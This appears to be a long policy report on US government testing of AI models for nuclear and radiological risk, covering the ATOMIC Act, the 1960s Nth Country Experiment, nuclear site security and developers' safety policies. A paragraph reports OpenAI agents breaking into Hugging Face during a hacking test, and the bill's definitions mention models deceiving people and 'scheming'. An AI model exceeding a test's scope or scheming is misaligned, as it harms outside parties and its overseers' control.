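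Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether advanced models produce sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. The programme would also help develop containment procedures and technical standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) adds that developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. The programme would last seven years, and DOE would report to Congress annually, starting after one year. Under Biden's memorandum, by contrast, the reports went to the president and developers took part voluntarily.

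According to Deseret News (2026), the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model giving help that is likely to serve the unlawful development, acquisition or use of a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The term also covers generating Restricted Data; losing control of weapons, material or facilities; unauthorised access to such an AI system by a terrorist group or foreign adversary; and "scheming" that involves weapons or facilities. Scheming usually means that a model covertly pursues its own aims.

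This is in some respects wider than the NNSA's known work on Claude, which concerned misuse by people. The mention of Restricted Data also matters because it implies that a model can generate such data, and existing rules leave the status of a model's output unclear. The bill may address radiological risk more narrowly than Biden's memorandum does, because nothing in the newspaper's summary of the definition clearly covers deliberately dispersing ordinary radioactive sources.

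Accounts differ on which developers would have to comply. Jacobs's office lists only one criterion, which is having invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify by using enormous computing power to train its models, and that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. The newspaper writes "per second", but training computation is measured as a total, so the bill presumably means 10^26 operations in all. The computing criterion would matter for a developer that trained a very large model on a modest budget. Deseret News expects the law to apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

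It is also uncertain how far the testing could delay a release. Deseret News reports that Maloy wants the tests done before models reach the public. Jacobs calls the provisions "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that the bill puts no guardrails on AI and that Congress can discuss those later. The announcement from Jacobs's office describes no power to delay or block a release.

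The same announcement includes no funding figure. Testing every covered developer's models would require cleared experts, secure computing and frequent updates, so without enough funding the NNSA's tests could be slow or superficial. A statute would still be more durable than the arrangement it replaces, because a president can end a memorandum without Congress but cannot repeal a law.

The bill has not advanced far. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that it went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee just before the August recess. FYI's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a bill tracker run by the American Institute of Physics, lists only its introduction. FYI's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) likewise lists only the introduction,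 in September 2025, of an earlier Senate bill for a more general DOE programme to evaluate advanced AI. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Coverage by developer

An agreement that permits the government to test a model, or sets out a procedure for doing so, is weak evidence that anyone has tested the model for nuclear risk. The laboratories' use of a model is also weak evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that scientists at the three weapons laboratories were to receive OpenAI's models for research and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety, but it describes no evaluation of how much the models could help someone build a weapon.

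The government can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. The NNSA can download the published parameters, install them on a classified system and test them there, and Biden's memorandum asked the agency to prepare for such transfers. The lack of an agreement with Meta, which released its Llama models with open weights, or with the Chinese company DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that the NNSA has not tested their models. But if the agency finds a serious problem, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a foreign developer may ignore the warning.

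When Deseret News asked about lesser-known companies, Caprio said that testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones, because many of them, such as DeepSeek, train on the larger companies' models. A model trained on another's answers can pick up some of its knowledge, but a test of the original model would not detect data that the smaller developer added or safeguards that it left out. Direct tests of open-weight models would be more reliable, and the NNSA could begin them without waiting for the bill.

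In the table, "none reported" means that neither the developer nor the government has publicly described such a test. Unannounced classified tests may have taken place.

| Developer | Agreement to test | Nuclear tests reported as done | Source | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | With the NNSA and with CAISI, both since 2024 | NNSA red teaming of Claude, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic; Axios; MeriTalk for CAISI | Results, which later models the NNSA tested, and whether testing continues |
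| OpenAI | With CAISI since 2024 | None reported | MeriTalk; Engadget for laboratory use | Whether the laboratories that use its models have also tested them for nuclear misuse |
| Google DeepMind | With CAISI, announced May 2026 | None reported | NIST | Whether NNSA experts have joined any CAISI evaluation |
| Microsoft | With CAISI, announced May 2026 | None reported | NIST | The same, and which models the agreement covers |
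| xAI | With CAISI, announced May 2026 | None reported | NIST | Whether NNSA experts have joined any CAISI evaluation |
| Meta (including open-weight models) | None known | None reported | No public source for a test | Whether the NNSA has tested downloaded copies |
| DeepSeek and other foreign developers of open-weight models | None known | None reported | No public source for a test | Whether the NNSA has tested downloaded copies, and how it would act on a bad result |

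## The case for leaving the judgement to government

NNSA officials and Anthropic agree that the agency is unusually well placed to test models for nuclear risk. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke about the pilot, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Jill Hruby, then head of the agency, said in a 2024 Department of Energy press release that it was "unique among federal agencies" in how it combines science with national security. Teresa Robbins, as acting head, told a House subcommittee that some of the agency's missions "exist nowhere else in the U.S. Government" (*Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*, 2025).

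Hruby and Robbins were comparing the NNSA with other parts of government, so their remarks do not show that a company would be unable to do the testing. Anthropic came closer to claiming this when it announced its classifier, writing that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". But Anthropic did not say that a company acting alone would be unable to do the testing, and its statement is consistent with a company doing part of the testing itself.

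The NNSA also wants to continue. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a budget request for fiscal year 2027, lists among the NNSA's priorities developing and retaining experts who can make "timely evaluations" of the radiological and nuclear knowledge in frontier models. They are to do so "at appropriate classification levels".

### The argument in steps

Neither the officials nor Anthropic spells out the whole argument, but their statements and the secrecy rules suggest the following reasoning. A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A physicist without a clearance can catch violations of physical law and arithmetic errors. But where the published record is incomplete or misleading, a wrong answer about weapon design may agree with everything the physicist has read. A company relying on that physicist could then raise a false alarm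 or, worse, dismiss an answer that would work.

A company could hire good physicists to work out the reference answers from open literature. The more accurate their answers, the more likely the answer key would count as Restricted Data, even though every source was public. The law is unsettled on whether that status would bind a private company, but the company would face a legal risk. It would also have an accurate guide to weapon design on its own computers, which could be more dangerous than anything the model had written.

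Publishing the scores could also help a weapon builder. A model's answers are of limited use to someone who cannot check them, and a score from a competent examiner partly substitutes for checking. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project depends on ten separate answers that the builder cannot verify. If the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten answers will be right about 60% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the chance is about one in 10,000. The builder could therefore use even a single overall score to decide which model to trust. Scores by topic would reveal more, and marks on individual answers would reveal the most.

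Finally, the government knows which steps have stopped real weapons programmes. The Department of Energy claims an "unparalleled command of nuclear science" for the NNSA's counterterrorism work, which includes assessing improvised devices and stolen foreign weapons. The agency also develops ways to detect foreign weapons programmes and plans roughly 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications in the year. It should learn from this work where weapon builders get stuck and what they try to buy. A private tester could rank questions by how hard they look to a physicist, but the NNSA could check whether an answer removes an obstacle that has held up a real programme. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA grades Claude this way.

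### The Nth Country Experiment

An experiment in the 1960s tested several of these claims. By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about an unspecified "Nth country" that might be next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US documents. In May 1964 the laboratory at Livermore began the experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could design a credible nuclear explosive from published sources.

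*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the three participants. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began half-time, and Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined in March 1965. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964, for research on beta decay, iron under high pressure and liquid helium. Dobson had seen a chain reaction modelled with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had gathered everything he knew about nuclear physics for his job interview, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

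The three could read anything unclassified. They could also ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, as long as they specified exactly what they wanted and the work used only openly available methods. They were to assume that workshops could make any part in any shape, and the laboratory excluded the production of nuclear material. The experiment therefore tested only design, which may be the easier part of a real programme.

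Anything the team designed would legally be Restricted Data, so the laboratory gave the team members Q clearances and had them work inside its fence, but it kept its own secrets from them. A committee of laboratory staff answered their requests only in writing, to avoid what *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) calls "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee never volunteered help. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated its replies, compared it to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the other way.

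Some hints got through anyway, and Dobson and Selden listed them in an appendix to Frank's report. Once, a secretary rushed around collecting notices of a seminar, apparently because they had gone out before anyone had declassified them, and the team concluded that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson also noted that none of the remarks they had picked up from colleagues would have counted as a leak from someone who knew nothing about weapon design. The team paid attention because it knew the speakers had that knowledge. An NNSA expert's mark on a model's answer would be informative for the same reason, whereas a weapon builder could not rely on the same mark from an uncleared physicist, which would only be an opinion.

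The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted its final one a year later. The work took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documents. Nobody built the device, but in April 1967 the laboratory gave the designers the results of an imaginary test. According to the National Security Archive, Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. In this account, they learned that only after their last briefing at Livermore, more than a year after the imaginary test. The April 1967 results may have been only the readings a real test would have produced, since the laboratory was still asking audiences in 1968 not to reveal anything classified to the two men.

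F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists, analysed the design with computer programs that the team did not have. Their calculations disagreed with some of the team's figures, and they thought that confidence in the expected explosive yield was unwarranted. The designers believed that their design was credible even without a test. They seem to have been right that it would explode, but it took people with secret knowledge to judge how well. The size of the disagreement is still secret.

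The experiment therefore supports the view that only cleared experts can grade a weapon design fully. It is also a reason not to overstate that view, because three newcomers produced a workable design without any expert telling them whether they were on the right track. A private tester with good physicists might make some progress too. But Frank told officials at the briefings that the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Dobson and colleagues also report that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, which is where an uncleared tester would be weakest.

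The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much better a weaker team would do with an AI model. A model might do some of the literature searches and calculations that the three had to request in writing, and perhaps supply some of the physics they already knew. Measuring that difference would take a new trial, and cleared experts would have to judge the designs again.

### How far the argument reaches

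The argument is convincing for answers about weapon design, and it also justifies keeping secret the test questions, the reference answers and the marks on individual answers.

This argument does much less to justify secrecy about when the NNSA tested a model, which version it received, whether the safeguards were switched on or how many experts took part. None of these facts would help anyone recognise a correct answer, and neither would a general description of the method, such as whether people or software asked the questions and whether the graders compared the model with an internet search. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates, which the NNSA had helped to establish, so the two can evidently separate publishable results from secret ones when they want to.

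Overall conclusions are a harder case, but the Nth Country Experiment is a precedent. Dobson and colleagues explain that two facts about it were unclassified: that the laboratory had carried out the experiment using only unclassified sources, and that it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. The government thus kept the design secret, but not the alarming conclusion that a small team could produce one from open sources. A statement that the NNSA had tested a particular Claude model, and had or had not found that it gave significant help, would be about as detailed.

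Unlike the 1967 result, a bad verdict on a model already on sale would point weapon builders to a tool they could use. The government would therefore have good reason to withhold such a verdict until the developer had fixed the problem. But if it published only the reassuring verdicts, people would soon learn to infer a bad verdict from silence. Publishing every verdict after the same delay would reduce both problems, except for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once released.

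The handling of the experiment's records also suggests that officials can keep more secret than they need to. The National Security Archive accepts that weapon design information deserves special protection, but thinks the reviewers who released the 1969 report "probably went too far" in what they withheld. They appear to have removed the team's reasons for preferring one basic type of weapon to another, although the government had already released those reasons in the 1967 report. The Archive has appealed. Reviewers of model test results would have a similar incentive to withhold too much, because they cannot undo a mistaken release but rarely get into trouble for an unnecessary deletion.

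The argument does not justify a government monopoly on radiological tests either, because little of the knowledge they require is Restricted Data. The NNSA does have relevant experience. It secures radioactive material, works to prevent smuggling and maintains a Nuclear Emergency Support Team of scientists who respond to incidents, so it may know of attempts that never became public. This experience is a good reason to ask the NNSA for a second opinion, but not to exclude other testers.

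### When public facts add up to a secret

Supporters of a wider role for government can reply, as the government did in the *Progressive* case, that harmless facts may become sensitive when combined. The Nth Country team, for example, worked from public material and produced a design that is still largely secret nearly sixty years later. Department of Energy reviewers also withheld the team's bibliography, presumably because a list of the useful publications would itself be a guide.

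The three physicists had no access to nuclear secrets, which also answers Heidy Khlaaf's objection, reported by the AI Now Institute, that a model without such access cannot reveal any. Whether a model can do what the physicists did depends on its abilities as well as its training data, and only a test can settle the question.

Lackner and Kara raise a similar worry about public documents on civil nuclear sites. They draw on two online meetings that they held in 2025 between AI companies and nuclear security experts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum. Participants thought that a model might also help an attacker by "filling in" what officials had redacted, and that information about one plant could reveal features of another built to the same design. Some of the experts were less worried, because older software can already sift large amounts of data and the newest models may not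 add much.

The reply strengthens the case for cleared graders in weapon design, where the combined facts may amount to Restricted Data, but it supports using different judges for the security of nuclear sites. A plant's operator and its regulator know better than a weapons designer whether a model has found a real weakness in the plant's security. Lackner and Kara want nuclear security experts and AI developers to assess these risks together, and argue that they can make significant progress without discussing the technical details of weapons.

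Taken too far, the reply would rule out almost any test of nuclear knowledge by a developer, because nearly every fact in a physics textbook could be part of a dangerous combination. It makes more sense to control the combinations than the individual facts. A developer could then write and grade separate questions on published physics, but would need to consult the NNSA before combining them into anything like a complete account of how to design a weapon.

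## The case that weapons secrets are the smaller part of the risk

The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a workable weapon design, but they didn't have to obtain the nuclear material for it. Many nuclear security experts think that obtaining the material is harder than designing the weapon, at least for a small group, and that a model's knowledge of weapon design therefore matters less than the government's testing implies. Some of them want developers to study how a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. Others doubt that language models add much to the nuclear danger.

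### Studying the security of nuclear sites

The constructive proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that ran workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that the experts began with the familiar difficulty of making progress without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum proposes to avoid this difficulty by working "upstream from weapons development", on the physical and cyber security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials.

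The workshops covered only how AI could help malicious people cause a nuclear catastrophe, not flaws in the AI systems that nuclear plants use. Lackner and Kara based their paper for the Vienna institute on these workshops, held online in July and October, and on separate consultations with experts from both fields. They asked which AI capabilities would help an attacker most, what is distinctive about assessing nuclear security, and who could put safeguards in place. Neither publication reports how many people took part or how many held each opinion, so it is hard to tell how broad the agreement was.

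The nuclear experts consistently named two outcomes as the worst: theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity potentially usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage of a nuclear facility, with severe harm to people and the environment.

Operators protect their sites with several independent barriers, so an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. They guard the most dangerous material most heavily, and they also rely on attackers not knowing the details of these protections. The Forum shares the worry that a model could piece together information from public documents, and adds that it could help draw up and refine a plan or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Lackner and Kara expect models to help most with choosing a target and planning the attack, because at the highest-risk sites someone would probably still have to get inside.

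The Forum suggests that strengthening and stress-testing site security may deserve more attention than model capabilities. It proposes that its own future work include threat scenarios shared with governments, more information sharing between the AI and nuclear fields, and evaluations that use no sensitive or classified material. It is unsure whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should do most of the protecting. Lackner and Kara, by contrast, think the burden will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, because sites differ too much for one set of AI safeguards to cover them all, and because anyone can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model. They recommend regular off-the-record meetings between the two communities and security plans that change as models improve. They also think governments may need to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear sites.

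The two publications agree on nearly everything, but they are not independent, since both draw on the same Forum-funded discussions. The Forum's members also sell the models, so they benefit if plant operators do much of the work of preventing attacks. The proposal still has an advantage, because a better fence or access check works against an attacker who uses any developer's model or none.

The Forum exaggerates when it writes that its approach "effectively" avoids the problem of secrecy. It acknowledges in its update that much of the important information about security procedures, weaknesses and threats is sensitive or classified, and that developers without it will struggle to design evaluations or set thresholds. The approach still depends on secrets, though about sites rather than weapons. That is an improvement, because plant operators can grade the answers. Testers can also invent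 a plant and choose its weaknesses, whereas they cannot choose whether a weapon design would work.

### Why material is the main obstacle for a small group

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large facilities, a lot of money and people with rare skills, and governments keep most of the existing material under armed guard. Lackner and Kara accept that a non-state group might build a crude device using information that is already public, but they conclude that the main obstacle for such a group is getting the material.

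Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reached a similar conclusion after a year-long study sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They interviewed specialists, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries, answered each of the main nuclear questions. The respondents broadly regarded AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps people who already have skills and resources more than it helps beginners. AI cannot produce the material, and the experts thought it could not replace hands-on experience in handling and assembling it.

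The survey measures opinion, and its respondents were judging models from 2025 or earlier. Bajema and Zarka favoured experts who advise governments because there are few real cases to study. They warn that their assessment could change quickly, particularly if AI becomes better at physical work through robotics.

The argument from scarce material is strong, but it does not by itself make design knowledge unimportant. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 50% chance of building a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 20,000. Perfect advice on design and construction could at most double that, by raising the 50% to 100%, while help that made the group ten times likelier to obtain the material would multiply it by ten. But if the group had only a 1% chance of building the device, perfect advice could multiply its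 overall chance by a hundred, though the risk would still be small, at 1 in 10,000. How much a model's design knowledge adds therefore depends on how difficult the group would find the design, which is again a question for cleared experts.

### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics point out that the basic science is about 80 years old. Bajema and Zarka call it "rather simple and well documented" in open publications, although they add that specific design information is much harder to get. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. His case supports the sceptics, since he got that far without a chatbot, but the government classified his work, which shows that officials thought it worth keeping secret.

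All nine states with nuclear weapons built their first ones without language models, so a state with enough money and scientists doesn't need a model's help. A model might still make a difference to a state with less money and fewer scientists.

The sceptics also doubt that many people would use a model for this purpose. Experts told Bajema and Zarka that violent groups mostly keep to methods they know, and that conventional weapons are easier to obtain and control. Many also said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that the government and the AI industry risk focusing on nightmare scenarios such as AI-designed nuclear bombs while neglecting more likely forms of terrorism.

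The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* covers research in which former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described strong enthusiasm for AI. Some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Yet its use of AI remained conventional, and the researcher, Juelich, took the findings as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, not nuclear ones. The study fits the sceptics' expectations about what such groups do now, but gives less support to the idea that they lack interest.

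Another complaint about the NNSA's work with Anthropic is that neither has said publicly what risk the tests found. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that Anthropic wants to monitor whether models can give users dangerous technical knowledge, which is a good reason to run tests but not a finding from them. The classifier's detection rate does not show what risk the tests found either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who doubts that the classifier has a purpose, said in September 2026 that "scientific claims require falsifiability". She was talking about claims that AI will kill everyone, but the same standard applies to claims of nuclear risk, which outsiders cannot disprove while the results stay secret.

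Sharing government knowledge with companies also creates a security risk, because each company that receives the NNSA's list of risk indicators is another place from which someone could steal it. If the list contains a lot of valuable information, sharing it creates some of the danger that the project was supposed to reduce. A developer could perhaps have written a less valuable list from open sources. Bajema and Zarka warn that governments that digitise classified weapon data for use with AI make the data easier to steal through hacking. A company that stores sensitive guidance faces the same threat.

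Some critics think the nuclear risk of AI lies outside weapons secrets. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) examines the risks that using generative AI to license nuclear plants poses to safety, security and non-proliferation. Testing what Claude tells a would-be weapon builder would not reveal a badly checked reactor licence.

### Why radiological attack is different

The argument from scarce material does not apply to attacks that spread radioactive material. An attacker needs no plutonium or enriched uranium, and many hospitals and industrial sites hold radioactive sources. Operators match protection to the danger, so these sources usually have lighter security than weapon material. A radiological attack could contaminate an area and cause panic, but it would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion.

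Sabotage of a power reactor is much more serious. Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation still has significant effects nearly 40 years later, as an example of what a successful attack might cause. An attacker would have to overcome the plant's security and safety systems, which the Forum's proposal addresses directly.

Ordinary radioactive sources get less attention. Lackner and Kara say the same concern applies to sites with highly radioactive material, but they left those sites out to keep their project manageable. The Frontier Model Forum includes radiological threats in the general aims of its nuclear programme, yet neither of the two worst outcomes in its update covers the theft of a hospital or industrial source. An attack using such a source is probably the kind a small group could most easily carry out.

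### Long tasks, state programmes and extreme harm

Models now do more than answer questions, though some of the sceptics' arguments treat them as just a faster way to look things up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops and other exchanges with more than 300 people, notes that leading systems can write and debug software and help users plan multi-step scientific or operational tasks, although their performance is uneven. A model that can run calculations, detect its errors and try again could replace some of the labour in a weapons project as well as some of the reading.

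In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on computers without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Khlaaf responded that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" before the agents reached the company's data. If she is right, the incident supports the Forum's emphasis on protecting the target. The incident is harder to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what people could look up. However, it offers little evidence about weapon design, and the most important control systems at nuclear sites are often cut off from outside networks.

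The argument from scarce material is also weaker for states. A government can build its own enrichment plant if it has the time and can avoid detection or withstand the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think that AI may soon replace some of the specialists who design weapons and conceal the work. They note that inspectors have long concentrated on the production of nuclear material because it needs large, visible facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work on the weapon can take place in small laboratories. Help with design would therefore shorten the stage that inspectors find hardest to detect, which makes weapons secrets more important for states than for small groups.

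Allison and Herzog describe a race between hiding nuclear programmes and detecting them. On an arbitrary scale, they put the starting ability to hide a programme at 20 and the ability to detect one at 50. They expect AI to improve concealment rapidly before the gains level off. Detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

A simple calculation from Allison and Herzog's starting values shows why this difference could matter. If the ability to hide doubled every two years while detection stayed the same, hiding would catch up with detection after about 2.6 years. A single 30-point jump in detection would delay this only until year four. The two-year doubling is an assumption for this example, and Allison and Herzog offer their model as a way to organise the debate, not as a forecast. They also discuss an objection from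 the scholar Montgomery that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that states probably already have people who can use it.

Bajema and Zarka agree that AI helps states more than it helps small groups, but they expect it to be of limited use to advanced nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs, and to states without access to classified data. A technically competent state that has no weapon yet but has acquired some secret information may therefore benefit most. Such a state could also customise an open-weight model on its own computers, where a filter on Claude would not detect the work.

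The European Leadership Network, a think tank, considers terrorist groups unlikely to acquire the capabilities needed for a nuclear weapon, but warns that a sponsoring state could supply materials or expertise. A group with that help would no longer face the obstacle that sceptics mainly rely on in their argument.

The last reply is that a low probability can still justify precautions if the harm is extreme. *Converging Risks* treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, so a very large consequence can outweigh a small threat. But the probability still matters. If an explosion would kill 100,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means 100 expected deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in 10 million means one expected death in a hundred years. These figures are illustrative and leave out the wars or panics that might follow. The possibility of extreme harm is a reason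 for governments to estimate the risk carefully, but not a reason to spend the next dollar on testing models rather than guarding material, since both could prevent the same explosion.

### Which evidence would separate the views

The most useful evidence would come from separately measuring how much a model helps with each stage of an attack. Teams with and without a model could plan a theft from an imaginary nuclear site, while other teams worked on weapon design inside a government laboratory. Cleared experts could grade the results. If the model helped much more with the theft, that would support the Forum's priorities. Substantial help with the design would be a reason to put more effort into the NNSA's tests, and little help with either would support the sceptics. The teams would need to include experienced engineers as well as beginners, because results from students are weak evidence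 about a state programme. Bajema and Zarka, who think AI has not transformed the danger so far, still recommend measuring many models regularly against a common baseline.

Reports from real use would help show what people intend. Anthropic could publish roughly how many of the conversations its classifier flagged were serious, and whether those people were asking about design, obtaining material or attacking a site. Investigators could report what they find on the computers of arrested plotters. If several years of such reports contained almost no serious nuclear cases, the sceptics' view of small groups would become much more convincing. The reports would reveal little about states, however, because states can run their own models in secret.

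*Converging Risks* suggests asking, for any AI policy, whether the evidence will arrive in time to change course. Developers and governments can measure a model's capabilities within months, but proof that a state has used AI to build a weapon may come only after inspectors or intelligence agencies discover the programme. They largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991.

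## What developers can test without secret knowledge

A developer doesn't need Restricted Data to check whether its model refuses nuclear requests, explains radiation correctly or helps someone plan a theft from a fictional nuclear site. Amazon has run a large trial that covered radiological attacks and the smuggling of weapon material, but not weapon design. Anthropic left the whole subject to the NNSA, including radiological risk, where little information is secret.

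### Why Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote, "We do not run internal evaluations for Nuclear and Radiological Risk." It repeated the sentence three months later in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. Both cards describe the NNSA's testing the same way the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card did. The results are not published, and Anthropic receives only general feedback.

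Secrecy only partly explains why Anthropic ran no internal tests for nuclear and radiological risk. It could have tested for radiological risk with experts who had no secret knowledge. It also ran no internal tests on chemical weapons, which Restricted Data does not cover. Anthropic said it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and leaves the rest to partners.

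Anthropic's published evidence therefore supports only part of its conclusion about CBRN risk. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the higher of its two CBRN thresholds, but all the CBRN test results in the model's system card concern biology. The chief executive and a designated officer make such decisions after considering all the evidence. That presumably included the NNSA's metrics, but readers cannot tell how much those metrics influenced the decision.

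### From CBRN to chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. In 2026, the company narrowed the policy's section on weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February and the first under version 3 of the policy, assesses four threats: the production of known chemical or biological weapons, the production of novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. These match the policy's categories, and none is specifically about nuclear or radiological weapons. In July, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5 with a section on chemical and biological evaluations, where the Opus 4.6 card had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations. The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists no nuclear or radiological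 section.

The new lower threshold resembles the old one but covers only chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Under the earlier policy, a bad enough finding from the NNSA could in principle have shown that a model had crossed a published threshold, which would have triggered stronger safeguards. The current categories contain no specific threshold for nuclear weapons, so outsiders know less about what Anthropic would do with such a finding.

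One of the four categories, the threat from automated research, might still apply. It concerns models that can replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of leading scientists, and Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of a field where this would be dangerous. The category would cover a model able to do the work of a weapons laboratory, but not one that helps a small state overcome a single obstacle.

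Anthropic says the February report covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic considers a chemical catastrophe less likely than a biological one because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks, any of which could alert the authorities. It gives priority to pandemics because AI could remove obstacles of knowledge and skill. For a small group seeking a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is material, so nuclear weapons would probably rank low by the same reasoning, but this is an inference from how Anthropic treats the other weapons.

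Anthropic may also have moved its coverage of nuclear risk to another document. It says it will separately address legal requirements that go beyond the report. The Opus 5 card refers to a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

None of this is evidence that the NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic described the partnership in the present tense in the Opus 4.6 card, published the same month as the report that left nuclear weapons out. Its usage policy still prohibited CBRN misuse as a whole.

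At least one developer besides Anthropic has narrowed its scope. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare several developers' safety policies. They find that Amazon's and Google DeepMind's policies cover all four CBRN fields, and they mark OpenAI's as having downgraded part of that range. A developer may have tested less than its policy commits it to consider.

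### Amazon's trial

The same paper describes the trial that Amazon ran with the firm Nemesys Insights to test whether an unreleased Amazon model helped non-experts plan CBRN attacks more than an ordinary internet search would. Such trials are rare outside biology. Of the ten earlier uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list, nine dealt only or mainly with biology, including Amazon's 2025 study, in which three experts assessed 120 prompts.

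The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 produced usable plans. Participants in the radiological part needed at least one college course related to radiation but could not have finished a relevant degree. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. Amazon excluded experts because it reasoned that they could plan an attack without a model, so the trial cannot show how much the model would help a state's scientists.

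One group planned with the model from the start, and a second used only a search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. This let the organisers measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Technical experts graded the science, while specialists in terrorism, organised crime or security work judged whether the attacker would carry out the plan without being caught. The graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

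Amazon set its standard for "material uplift" in advance. Plans made with the model had to score higher on at least one measure, and the difference had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

In the nuclear scenario, a fictional smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain enough material for one weapon and take it to another country. Participants did not have to design, build or use the weapon. Gupta and colleagues regard the theft and smuggling of material as the main nuclear risk from this kind of person, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's proposal to focus on the steps before weapons development. In the radiological scenario, a lone attacker with $7,500 tried to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation at a public event.

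The next table gives the main results. The estimated chance of delivery is the average for plans made with the model's help, using the lower of the technical and operational experts' estimates. For nuclear plans, delivery means getting the stolen material to its destination. The historical benchmark is the share of known real cases that reached delivery.

| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical benchmark |
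|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

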